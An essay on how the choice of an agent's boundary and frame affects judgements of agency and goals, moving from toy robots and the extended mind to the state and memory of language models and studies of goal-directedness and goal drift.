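*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another proposal, a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades AI systems partly on whether they keep a stable goal when someone tries to redirect them. A system that only reacts and has no goal gets level 0, and one that keeps its goals within a single context or for a short time gets level 2. Stability alone can't exclude trivial goals, because a twitcher that reads out its list is also very hard to redirect.

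Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how their responses depend on their past, without referring to goals. Class I systems have no memory. Class II systems have memory but a fixed rule for using it. In Class III systems, the rule changes as a result of the system's own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. On this view, the settler and the patroller are not agents because they react only to the present room, and the twitcher is not an agent because it follows a fixed list. A robot that had learned to go to R might be one.

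Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on the observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their classes also depend on where the observer draws the line between the state and the rule. Suppose a learning robot stores a number that sets how likely it is to move, and raises or lowers that number after each success or failure. The robot is in Class III if the number counts as part of the rule, because the rule then changes, but in Class II if the number counts as part of the state, because a fixed rule then updates the whole state. If the state includes the whole history, every learner whose learning depends only on what it has observed and done is in Class II, because a fixed function then maps its history to its next action.

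## Is memory outside the system part of the agent?

A robot can keep a record on a wall as easily as in a memory chip. Suppose the patroller can't tell the two rooms apart, and its motor takes a destination instead of an order to move. To patrol, it has to keep track of where it was last. It does this with a flag that always points to one of the rooms, and that it can see and turn from either. At each step, the robot goes to the room the flag points to, then turns the flag to point to the room it just left. It starts in L with the flag pointing to R, so it goes to R, then to L, and so on.

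An observer can draw the boundary of the agent around the robot and the flag, or around the robot alone.

| | Flag inside the agent | Flag outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the flag | Remembering | Acting |
| Looking at the flag | Recalling | Perceiving |
| Options at each step | Go to L or R | Go to L or R, and turn the flag or leave it |
| Memory needed | One bit | None |
| Run | R L R L R L R L R L | R L R L R L R L R L |

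Both descriptions cover the same possible devices. If the flag is outside the robot, a deterministic robot without memory takes one of four actions for each of two flag positions, which allows 4 × 4 = 16 rules. If the flag is inside, each of two memory states leads to one of four combinations of destination and next state, which also allows 16 rules.

The two boundaries lead to different attributions, though. Suppose someone turns the flag to point to R while the robot is in R. The robot then stays there and misses a visit to L. If the flag is inside the agent, that person has altered the robot's memory, and the robot acts sensibly on a false belief about where it was last, whereas if the flag is outside, the person has planted misleading evidence. Either way, an observer can attribute to the robot the goal of changing rooms.

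Whether patrolling requires memory also depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. A robot that can't tell the rooms apart and has neither a flag nor a memory averages at most about five changes of room in ten steps, which it achieves by choosing destinations at random. With a flag in its surroundings, a robot without memory makes all ten changes. Kagan and colleagues would put the robot in their class of systems without memory if the flag is outside the boundary, and in a class with memory if the flag is inside.

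*Boundaries vs Frames* distinguishes between dividing up the world's objects and dividing up its state, meaning the facts about it. The agent's boundary can be drawn either way. For example, an observer could describe the building by which room the robot is in and whether the flag points to that room. Together these facts determine the flag's position, so the description is complete. If the second fact counts as the robot's memory, that memory never changes, because the flag never points to the room the robot is in. The device then looks just like the original patroller, whose only rule was to move at every step.

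### Optimality depends on the boundary

Jiang shows that the optimal policy can change with the boundary, as the value functions do. A given policy's average total reward from the start of a run doesn't change, since anyone can measure it by running the policy many times. The patroller therefore changes rooms ten times wherever the boundary is, but the best an agent could have done may differ.

What an observer counts as part of a person's knowledge affects which goals the observer can infer from the person's choices, as a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples shows. Someone has to choose one of two doors and then open one of the two closed boxes behind it. Behind each door, one box contains a prize. The prize is in the left-hand box 90% of the time behind door 1 and 50% of the time behind door 2, so a person who wants it should choose door 1 and open the left-hand box. Suppose a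 hidden camera films the inside of the boxes, and an observer counts the camera's picture as part of what the person knows. Someone with that picture would always win, whichever door they chose, so the choice of door 1 is no longer evidence that the person wants the prize.

Jiang uses the example to show that an expert's behaviour can be useless to a learner who sees less than the expert does. The example also shows how an observer can lose a correct attribution by assuming an agent has more information than it does, as happened with the recorder in the absent-minded driver's car.

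In the extreme case, which Jiang calls "boundary 0", the state includes the result of every chance event that will matter. The environment then has no randomness after the start, and the optimal agent knows every result in advance. If we infer people's goals by comparing them with that agent, we have to conclude that anyone who buys a losing lottery ticket either made a mistake or wanted to lose.

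### Otto's notebook

An observer needs a principle for deciding which records belong to an agent, or the boundary will be arbitrary. Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind*, propose one based on how a record works. Their first example is Tetris, in which players judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players often turn the shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. If an implant in the brain did the turning, we would count that as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should count the turning on the screen too, because only its location is different.

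They extend this to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, and remembers the address. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook. They rely on four features of the notebook:

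- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

The patroller's flag has the first three features. Conscious acceptance is hard to apply to a robot, but the robot at least set the flag itself. A log that a robot never reads lacks the first feature, so it wouldn't count as the robot's memory even if it were inside the casing. One could check a language model's memory files for the same features.

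The fourth feature depends on the past, so it raises the same problem as Swampman. If a stranger secretly swapped Otto's notebook for an exact copy, Otto would behave as before, even though he hadn't written the entries in it.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that Clark and Chalmers commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy", because a thing can be closely connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to them, quotes their joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. The joke does not address Clark and Chalmers's claim, which is about the system that the person and the tool form together. The pencil need not think that 2 + 2 = 4 to be part of that system, just as nobody supposes that a single neuron thinks it.

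Even so, connection alone can't be enough, because then every wall a robot bumps into would be part of the robot. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind but identifies a second main criticism, that its supporters can't say what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, reject the charge of fallacy but agree that it is an open question when thinking spreads across a connected system. They propose that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its states mean, and it is hard to see how a robot and a flag could do that.

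Other critics argue that the four features are neither necessary nor sufficient. People remember many things they never consciously accepted, and they sometimes doubt their memories.

Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that a notebook is too easy to lose. They answer that a person's connection to the notebook only has to be reliable, and that brains fail too, through injury, sleep or drink.

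The boundary could also move inwards. Clark and Chalmers cite Herbert Simon's suggestion that we treat a person's internal memory as an external resource, which the "real" inner processes search much as they search the surroundings. They suspect that most people would find the resulting mind too small. On this view, a robot's memory chips would be outside the agent, just as a flag on the wall is.

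We can say that Otto wants to see the exhibition whether or not we count his notebook as part of his mind. If we don't count it, we have to add that he believes the notebook contains the address, and Clark and Chalmers find explanations of this kind needlessly complex. This choice therefore mainly affects which beliefs we attribute to him.

### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the boundary is only one of four choices an observer has to make before calling something an agent. They call the set of choices a *reference frame*. Each choice belongs to one of four conditions for agency, which they take largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues.

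1. **An agent is distinct from its surroundings.** There are often several reasonable boundaries. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person's equipment for acting and observing or just an object in the hand.
2. **An agent is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, but a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Abel and colleagues say that the answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
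3. **An agent has a goal.** Since every system fits some trivial goal, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. **An agent adapts.** A system that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't adaptive if the observer treats the whole rule from inputs to outputs as one fixed thing.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a reference frame because each condition for agency does. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't give a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a reference frame. They also leave open how an observer should choose a frame.

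Some of the four choices are more troubling than others. Choosing a boundary partly means choosing which system to ask about, and a person and a person with a stick can unsurprisingly have different properties. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case also rests on the other conditions. The condition on adapting matters most for histories, because a popular test for agents relies on it.

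### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It slips on ice and goes the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

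$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will switch to choosing left.

The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If where the mouse ended up no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice had no effects at all, it would have no reason to adjust to anything.

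This test excludes many systems that happen to fit a goal. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The twitcher would read out its list whatever its moves achieved, so its trivial goal doesn't help it pass. The settler also fails, because if someone swaps the wires for "move" and "stay", it keeps ordering a move and so stays in L for all ten steps.

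Kenton and colleagues also conclude that a thermostat connected to a cooler fails the test for agency, as do most AI systems once their training is over. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so it passes if the observer includes the process that created it. A trained system likewise passes if its training is included. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Biehl and Virgo, by contrast, interpret a machine without considering how it was made.

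The test's result also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the readings makes the thermometer the goal, and leaving out the blueprint makes it the decision.

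### A learner is a fixed policy over histories

The test relies on distinguishing a policy that changes from one that stays the same. For example, suppose a learning robot has two commands. With normal wiring, command 1 takes it to R and command 2 takes it to L. With swapped wiring, they do the reverse. The robot tries each command once and then keeps using the one that took it to R. If the two did equally well, it uses command 1.

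| Wiring | Commands | Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 2 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | R L R R R R R R R R |
| Swapped | 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 | L R R R R R R R R R |

If "policy" means what the robot does from step 3 onwards, swapping the wires changes the policy from "always 1" to "always 2", so the robot adapts and passes the test. If the commands do nothing, the two trials tie and the robot uses command 1 in either room, as it should.

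If the state is redefined as the whole history, the robot's policy includes the two trials and the instruction to repeat the better command. That policy is the same under both wirings, so the robot fails the test.

The same thing happens to any learner. It learns about the effects of its actions through its observations, which are already in the history. Its rule from histories to actions could change only if something outside the history intervened, such as a technician who rewrites its program. Under the causal test, then, putting the history into the state means that no system is an agent unless the observer includes its creation. The effect on score sheets is the opposite, because every deterministic system acquires a goal. Discrimination fails either way, and preservation fails as well, because the learning robot was an agent under the narrower description.

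Kenton and colleagues don't discuss full histories, but their treatment of learning fits this conclusion. They explain a change of policy by imagining that the mouse repeats its task many times and adapts only between attempts. In another example, a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines, and the policy in round 2 depends on the choice and payout in round 1. When they remove round 1 from the diagram, the remaining policy responds directly to how the machines pay. An observer who keeps round 1 could draw the round 2 choice as a fixed function of what happened in round 1. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether the method discovers an agent.

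A formal result about learning supports the same conclusion. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, so that there is no difference between an agent and a policy. To describe learning, the observer chooses a *basis*, which is a set of simpler agents. A *learning rule* σ then picks one member of the basis after each history. The basis generates the agent λ if, for every history h that can occur,

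$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h)$$

The agent always does what the chosen member would do. They prove that for every agent in every environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. Any agent can therefore count as searching through other agents, but it counts as having already settled if the observer adds it to the basis.

If the basis is "always 1" and "always 2", the learning robot switches between the two and then settles on one. If the basis is "always go to R" and "always go to L", and the run never ends, the flag-turning patroller switches forever. It then meets the paper's definition of a continual learning agent, one that never settles on a member of the basis, although it learns nothing. If the basis includes the patroller's own policy, the patroller never needs to switch.

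### Arbitrary, or relative like velocity?

Describing the patroller with or without its flag is like describing a car's velocity in different frames, because anyone who knows how the robot and the flag behave can work out either description from the other. The comparison fits goal-directedness scores less well, since they are also relative to a frame but no formula converts a score for one target into a score for another. Observers agree about the patroller's run, and about what the robot does if someone turns the flag, whether or not they count the flag as part of the agent. The rule for carrying interpretations over to a finer machine doesn't apply directly, because the flag is an input to the robot alone but not to the robot with its flag. The attribution should therefore be translated rather than given up.

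We can treat adaptation similarly by reporting the experiment without the word "policy". The learning robot reaches R under both wirings after two trials, while the settler reaches it under only one. These facts are the same whether we say the learner's rule changed or its state did. A learner's policy is fixed when defined over full histories, just as a moving car is at rest in a frame that moves with it, but the learner still behaves differently from the settler.

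The comparison with velocity is limited because physicists get equally good predictions from any steadily moving frame, while some frames for agents are better than others. Abel and colleagues make this point about their own definition in the 2023 paper, concluding that "the choice of basis is not arbitrary". A designer who trains a neural network has an obvious basis, the possible settings of its weights, and limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice further. They also test two learners in a grid world that occasionally switches between ten versions. The learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than the one that gradually stopped. So once the basis is fixed, knowing whether a learner settles can help predict how much reward it earns.

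This is hard to square with the 2025 paper, which calls such choices arbitrary. Abel and colleagues suggest in that paper that the intentional stance could become a principle for selecting frames by their power to predict or explain, in which case the choice would no longer be arbitrary. However, an observer can't fully rely on the designer's defence, because they may not know what is inside the robot or what it was built to do.

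Observers can also agree about everything that happens but disagree about what it is evidence for. Suppose the patroller's flag jams while pointing to L, so the robot goes to L and stays there. If the flag is outside the agent, the world has changed and the robot has failed to adapt, which is evidence that it never had the goal of patrolling. If the flag is inside the agent, the robot has suffered something like amnesia, which we don't usually treat as evidence that someone never had a goal. The observers therefore need to settle the boundary before the flag jams, on grounds such as how reliably the robot used it. Otherwise, each can choose the boundary that protects the attribution they already prefer.

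## What is the state of a language model?

Several records could serve as a language model's memory, as the flag did for the patroller, and they disappear at different times. How the model produces text determines which of them belong in its state.

A language model takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities also depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed while the model writes.

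| Candidate for the state | What it contains | When it disappears | Does it add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model learned in training | When someone retrains or deletes the model | Yes, but the same in every conversation |
| Context window | The tokens the model can use for the current request | When the request ends, unless someone sends them again | Yes |
| Key-value cache | Intermediate results for those tokens | Minutes or hours after its last use | Not if the window still holds every token |
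| Scratchpad | Text the model writes before it answers | After the answer or later, depending on the model | Only the results of random choices |
| External memory | Files, stored chats and summaries | When a person or a program deletes it | Yes, once the original text has left the window |

The weights alone can't be the state. They are the same whether a conversation is about tax or horses, so an observer can't predict the next token just from them. They work like a policy, and the observer still has to specify which states it applies to.

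### The context window as the state of a Markov chain

The *context window* is the text that the model can use while it writes a response, including the response so far. According to Anthropic's Claude developer guide, *Context windows*, it also includes instructions, documents, tool descriptions and tool results. In late 2026, most of the newer Claude models had room for a million tokens. The window's contents don't carry over to the next request automatically. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, an application has to send the earlier messages again or have OpenAI store them.

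*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the contents of the window as a complete state. A *Markov chain* is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, like an MDP with no actions to choose. Each state in the paper's chain is a sequence of tokens. Each step adds a token to the end and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one.

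Suppose there are two tokens and the window holds three. There are 2 sequences of one token, 4 of two tokens and 8 of three, so the chain has 14 states. For a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, the number of non-empty sequences is

$$T + T^2 + \dots + T^K = \frac{T\,(T^K - 1)}{T - 1}$$

GPT-3, from 2020, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, which gives it about 10^9628 possible states. A vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of a million would give about 10^5,000,000. Zekri and colleagues point out that GPT-3's training text contained only about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so training covered almost none of its states. The model therefore can't be looking up its answers in a table the way Block's machine does.

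If the two tokens are L and R, the small chain can produce the twitcher's run when started with L L L. After the same three rooms, the twitcher always goes to the same room next, so the chain needs only one fixed response to each full window. The window contains R R L after step 3 and again after step 10, so from step 11 the chain repeats its last seven moves forever. The window and the full history are the same state only until the window fills up. After that, the window can return to an earlier state, which the full history never does.

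Once the window is full, the model also starts to lose the prompt, the text it started from. Zekri and colleagues prove that if every token always has some chance of coming next, the chain settles into the same long-run pattern whatever the prompt was. A tiny model they trained on 0s and 1s settled after about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness, but had not settled after a million steps at a low level. In such a chain, an instruction that has left the window can affect later text only through what the model wrote while the instruction was still there.

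Deployed systems often handle a full window differently from the chain. Anthropic returns an error if a request is too long, and if the window fills up while a recent model is writing, the response stops. Chat applications may drop the oldest text first, as the chain does.

### Rebuilding the cache from the tokens

A model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, and a mechanism called *attention* adds information from earlier tokens' lists to it. Each token also has a *key*, which helps determine how relevant it is to later tokens, and a *value*, which contains the information they take from it. Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so a program can store them in a *key-value cache* instead of computing them again for every new token.

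Let x be a token's list of numbers, with the token's position below and the layer above. Then

$$x_i^{(1)} = \text{Embed}(t_i), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = F_l\bigl(x_1^{(l)}, \dots, x_i^{(l)}\bigr)$$

where Embed turns token t into its first list and F is the computation in layer l. The first lists depend only on the tokens. Each later list depends only on lists from the layer below, so it too depends only on the tokens. The model gets the keys and values from these lists by fixed calculations. Anyone who has the weights and all the tokens can therefore delete the cache and rebuild it.

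Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this on six small models in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Each model wrote 30 tokens with a cache and 30 without one, always choosing the most probable token, and the two texts were identical. Working without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. A cache uses a lot of memory, 136 kilobytes per token in the largest of these models, so companies don't keep it for long. Anthropic lets developers choose between five minutes and an hour (*Prompt caching*), and Microsoft has an extended option of up to 24 hours (*Prompt caching*). Someone can still continue a conversation a week later, because the application sends the old text and the model computes the cache again.

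The rebuilt cache may differ slightly from the old one, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. If we keep only three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared runs with and without a cache on three models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Every pair of texts differed somewhere with 16-bit numbers, but the chosen tokens no longer differed with the more precise 32-bit numbers. Their texts had up to 128 tokens, so small errors had more chances to change the text than in the 30-token test. A tiny error changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, but every later token is then computed from a different sequence.

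Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested whether the cache itself carries these differences. Lorup stopped a model partway through its answers to 200 science questions, then had it continue each answer once from the cache it had built while writing and once from a cache rebuilt from the same tokens. With 16-bit numbers, the two continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions, although the share of correct answers changed by only one percentage point. With 32-bit numbers, none differed. When Lorup swapped the two caches in some of the cases that differed, the continuation followed the cache in all 24 cases with one version of the model and in all 43 with a later version.

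Replaying a run exactly may therefore require the cache or a record of how the program built it. For other purposes the tokens are usually enough, since rounding errors add no information about the conversation.

### When the cache contains more than the window

The argument for rebuilding the cache relies on all the tokens still being available. Some models use *sliding-window attention*, in which each token takes information only from a fixed number of the most recent tokens. As the program adds new keys and values, it deletes the oldest ones. It doesn't recompute the rest, which it computed when older tokens were still in the window.

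In a toy model with two layers and a window of two tokens, the tokens are numbers, and each layer adds the previous position's number to the current one.

| Tokens | After layer 1 | Third position after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 5, 6, 2 | 8 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, rebuilt after the first token has gone | 1, 2 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the window contains 1, 1 when the model reaches the third position. The results differ because the cached number for the second position is 6 in one row and 1 in the other. The 6 includes the 5 that has left the window, so a program that rebuilds the cache from the last two tokens can't recover it.

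In general, each layer can bring information forward by up to W − 1 positions if the window holds W tokens, so a model with L layers can be affected by a token up to

$$L\,(W-1)$$

positions back. This formula appears in the work of DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, who also tested whether models make use of the possibility. They gave five models a secret code followed by filler text, then asked for the code. The cache kept only the latest 512 positions, and the models chose between four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

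When the code had just become inaccessible, the smallest model was right 32% of the time, Mistral 7B 97% and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model from Meta, 100%. If the program instead rebuilt the cache from the last 512 tokens, the models did no better than guessing. In a harder test, a statement that the code would follow a certain marker appeared at least 512 tokens before the marker and code. After the code had also left the cache, Muse Glimmer was right 63% of the time and Mistral 40%, while the other three scored close to chance.

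The same window can therefore occur with different caches, and knowing the cache can improve predictions of what the model writes next. Zekri's chain describes a program that recomputes everything from the window, but not one that keeps a rolling cache. The Markov property holds again if the state is either the rolling cache or a long enough stretch of text. A stretch of text can be enough because, as *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) points out, the output can depend on at most L(W − 1) + 1 positions.

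Even if an earlier token can influence a model's output, the model may not be able to use the information in it. The original Mistral 7B had 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, so information could in theory travel about 131,000 positions. Yet *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) found that this version stopped retrieving facts at a distance between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, almost exactly one window. DeLise and Cromelin's test was easier because the model only had to favour the right token out of four.

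The retained text needn't be continuous either. Many models do badly if the program deletes the first few tokens, which receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the usual remedy of keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent ones.

*Recurrent* models, such as Mamba, don't store separate results for each token. They have a state of fixed size and update it with every new token:

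$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, t_t)$$

Here h is the state and the second t is the latest token. A fact can survive in h indefinitely if every update preserves it, whereas a rolling cache can carry a fact only a limited number of tokens. But because its state has a fixed size, a recurrent model must end up in the same state after some different histories, as the difference counter does. If the state has a million bits and the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, each token can carry 16 bits. The number of possible texts of 62,501 tokens is then larger than the number of states, so at least two of those texts must leave the model in the same state. An ordinary cache avoids this by growing with the text.

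### The scratchpad

Many recent models write text for their own use, called a *scratchpad*, before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls its contents reasoning tokens, and Anthropic calls them thinking. A model might use the scratchpad to restate a problem, try an approach and check the result. While the scratchpad is in the context window, it affects the next token in the same way as any other text there.

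If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole scratchpad, so the scratchpad adds no information beyond the prompt. It stores results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, which it may be unable to do in a single step. If the model picks tokens at random, the scratchpad also records which ones it picked, and the prompt alone isn't enough to recover them.

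Suppose a user asks a model to think of an animal and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model writes "otter" in its scratchpad and answers "I've thought of one." If the program deletes the scratchpad before the first question, no record of the otter remains in the text. The model can still give answers that are consistent with each other, but they may fit a different animal, such as a badger.

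Anthropic removes the thinking from earlier turns for its older models, but keeps it by default for most of its recent ones. Developers receive that thinking as encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next message. For some accounts, Anthropic returns an error if anyone has changed the earlier conversation, unless the developer agrees to drop the affected blocks. So two conversations can look identical to the user while the model is in different states, because its earlier thinking mentions an otter in one and a badger in the other.

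### Files, searches and summaries

External memory lasts beyond a request, and often beyond a conversation. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets a model create, read, change and delete files that persist between sessions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps notes for itself, such as mistakes to avoid, in a file called MEMORY.md. According to Anthropic, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file at the start of a session, whichever comes first. Until the agent opens the file, the rest is stored but unavailable to it, like the recorder in the absent-minded driver's car.

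A *retrieval store* holds text that a model can search. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison found that Claude's memory of past chats consisted of two search tools, which returned passages from the original conversations. Anthropic now also offers a memory generated from a user's chats. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work*, a user can pause this memory, which keeps the record but stops Claude from using it. A paused memory is much like the robot's unread log.

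When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, *compaction* replaces part of it with something shorter. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a method in which Claude summarizes the older turns, and the latest turns can stay word for word. OpenAI puts earlier state and reasoning into an encrypted item that isn't meant for people to read. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts compaction by default when the window is 90% full. If the model has a memory tool, Inspect first sends it a warning to save what it needs, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

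A summary stands in for the history, as a belief state does, but it may not keep everything that matters. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy early in a long conversation about recipes, and the summary leaves it out. If no other record includes the allergy, the model is in the same state as if the user had never mentioned it.

An observer can predict the next token from the window alone, but needs the external memory files to predict a longer run. The window may show that an agent is about to open MEMORY.md, but it doesn't yet show the file's contents, which enter the window next. Over the agent's whole run, then, the window alone lacks the Markov property, though the window and the files together may have it. Even together they can lack it if something else changes the files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* allows several agents to share a store and lets developers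 restore earlier versions. A prediction has to include the files whether they count as part of the agent or as part of its environment, like the patroller's flag.

### Can a stateless system be an agent?

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that stateless systems "do not qualify as agents", and gives the example of a model that processes each input independently, without context or memory. Bent requires an agent, at minimum, to have lasting effects on its environment, pursue adaptable goals through several steps, and maintain some representation of the environment that persists between interactions.

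The same language model can pass or fail the third requirement, depending on what counts as an interaction. The model itself retains nothing between requests. A conversation has a state because the application keeps the transcript and sends it again with each request. A personal assistant built on the model keeps a state in its files from one conversation to the next. A single request also has a state inside it, because each token the model writes changes the state from which it chooses the next. Some Claude models can write 128,000 tokens in one response.

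Applying the requirement to the model alone would have strange results. Suppose one server keeps the key-value cache between messages, and another deletes it and rebuilds it from the transcript. Only the first keeps a state of its own, but both produce the same replies, apart from rounding differences. If the first server's cache expired after five minutes, the model would stop being an agent whenever a user took six minutes to reply.

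The requirement makes more sense for whole applications, and Bent's examples suggest that reading. Bent counts an assistant that remembers a user's preferences as an agent, and says that whether a language model with tools counts depends on how it is set up. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly distinguishes a stateless model from an agent that runs such a model in a loop and accumulates state.

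Even for whole applications, the requirement may be too strict. Someone could restart a chess program before every move and give it only the current position, including a few facts about the past such as whether the king has moved. The program can still play as well as one that runs throughout the game, and predicting that it will try to win works equally well. The settler needs no memory either. Bent could still decline to call these systems agents, but not on the ground that they can't pursue anything over several steps. It does follow, though, that a system can't keep working on a task from one request to the next unless a transcript, a file or something else preserves the facts it needs. For the chess program, the board does this.

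## Do a language model's goals depend on which memory is counted?

A language model on a long task relies on text much as the chess program relies on the board, and that text can change while the weights stay fixed. If the model's behaviour changes with the text, a goal attributed to the weights alone won't predict the change, but a goal that depends on the text might.

### How much of its ability a model uses

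A model that fails at a task may still have been pursuing it, since the task may be too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's result with the result it would get if it used all its relevant abilities. Let R be the total reward, π the model's policy, π₀ a policy that acts at random, and Π_c the set of policies with the model's level of ability. Goal-directedness is then

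$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

The score is 1 for a model that performs as well as its abilities allow and 0 for one that does no better than chance. It is a graded version of optimality within a restricted class, where the class is limited by ability instead of memory.

In one task, the model is given three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each measurement has a typical error of 10%, but the model can take any number of measurements. Everitt and colleagues separately test how well the model estimates the height of a single block, and use its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the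 model's own 16.5. The model's towers are then 1.5 centimetres taller than random ones, compared with 2 for the simulated towers, so the score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The longer text of the larger task didn't explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a perfect score.

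The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Each run begins with a fresh context window, so this consistency is evidence of a tendency in the weights. But the text in the window also matters, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when instructed to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

These scores all concern the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A low score could therefore mean that a model does not pursue any goal very strongly, or that it is balancing the goal in its context window against another in its weights.

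### Drifting from a goal that is still in the window

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models keep to a goal over a long run. A model manages a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the window, tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Emails and news articles then push it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. If the model puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2.

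The experiment tested four models, with 20 runs for each setting. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. A more insistent prompt reduced drift in every case.

In a harder version, the model had instructions to pursue profits for a while, as a means to cutting emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, although it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from the profit phase.

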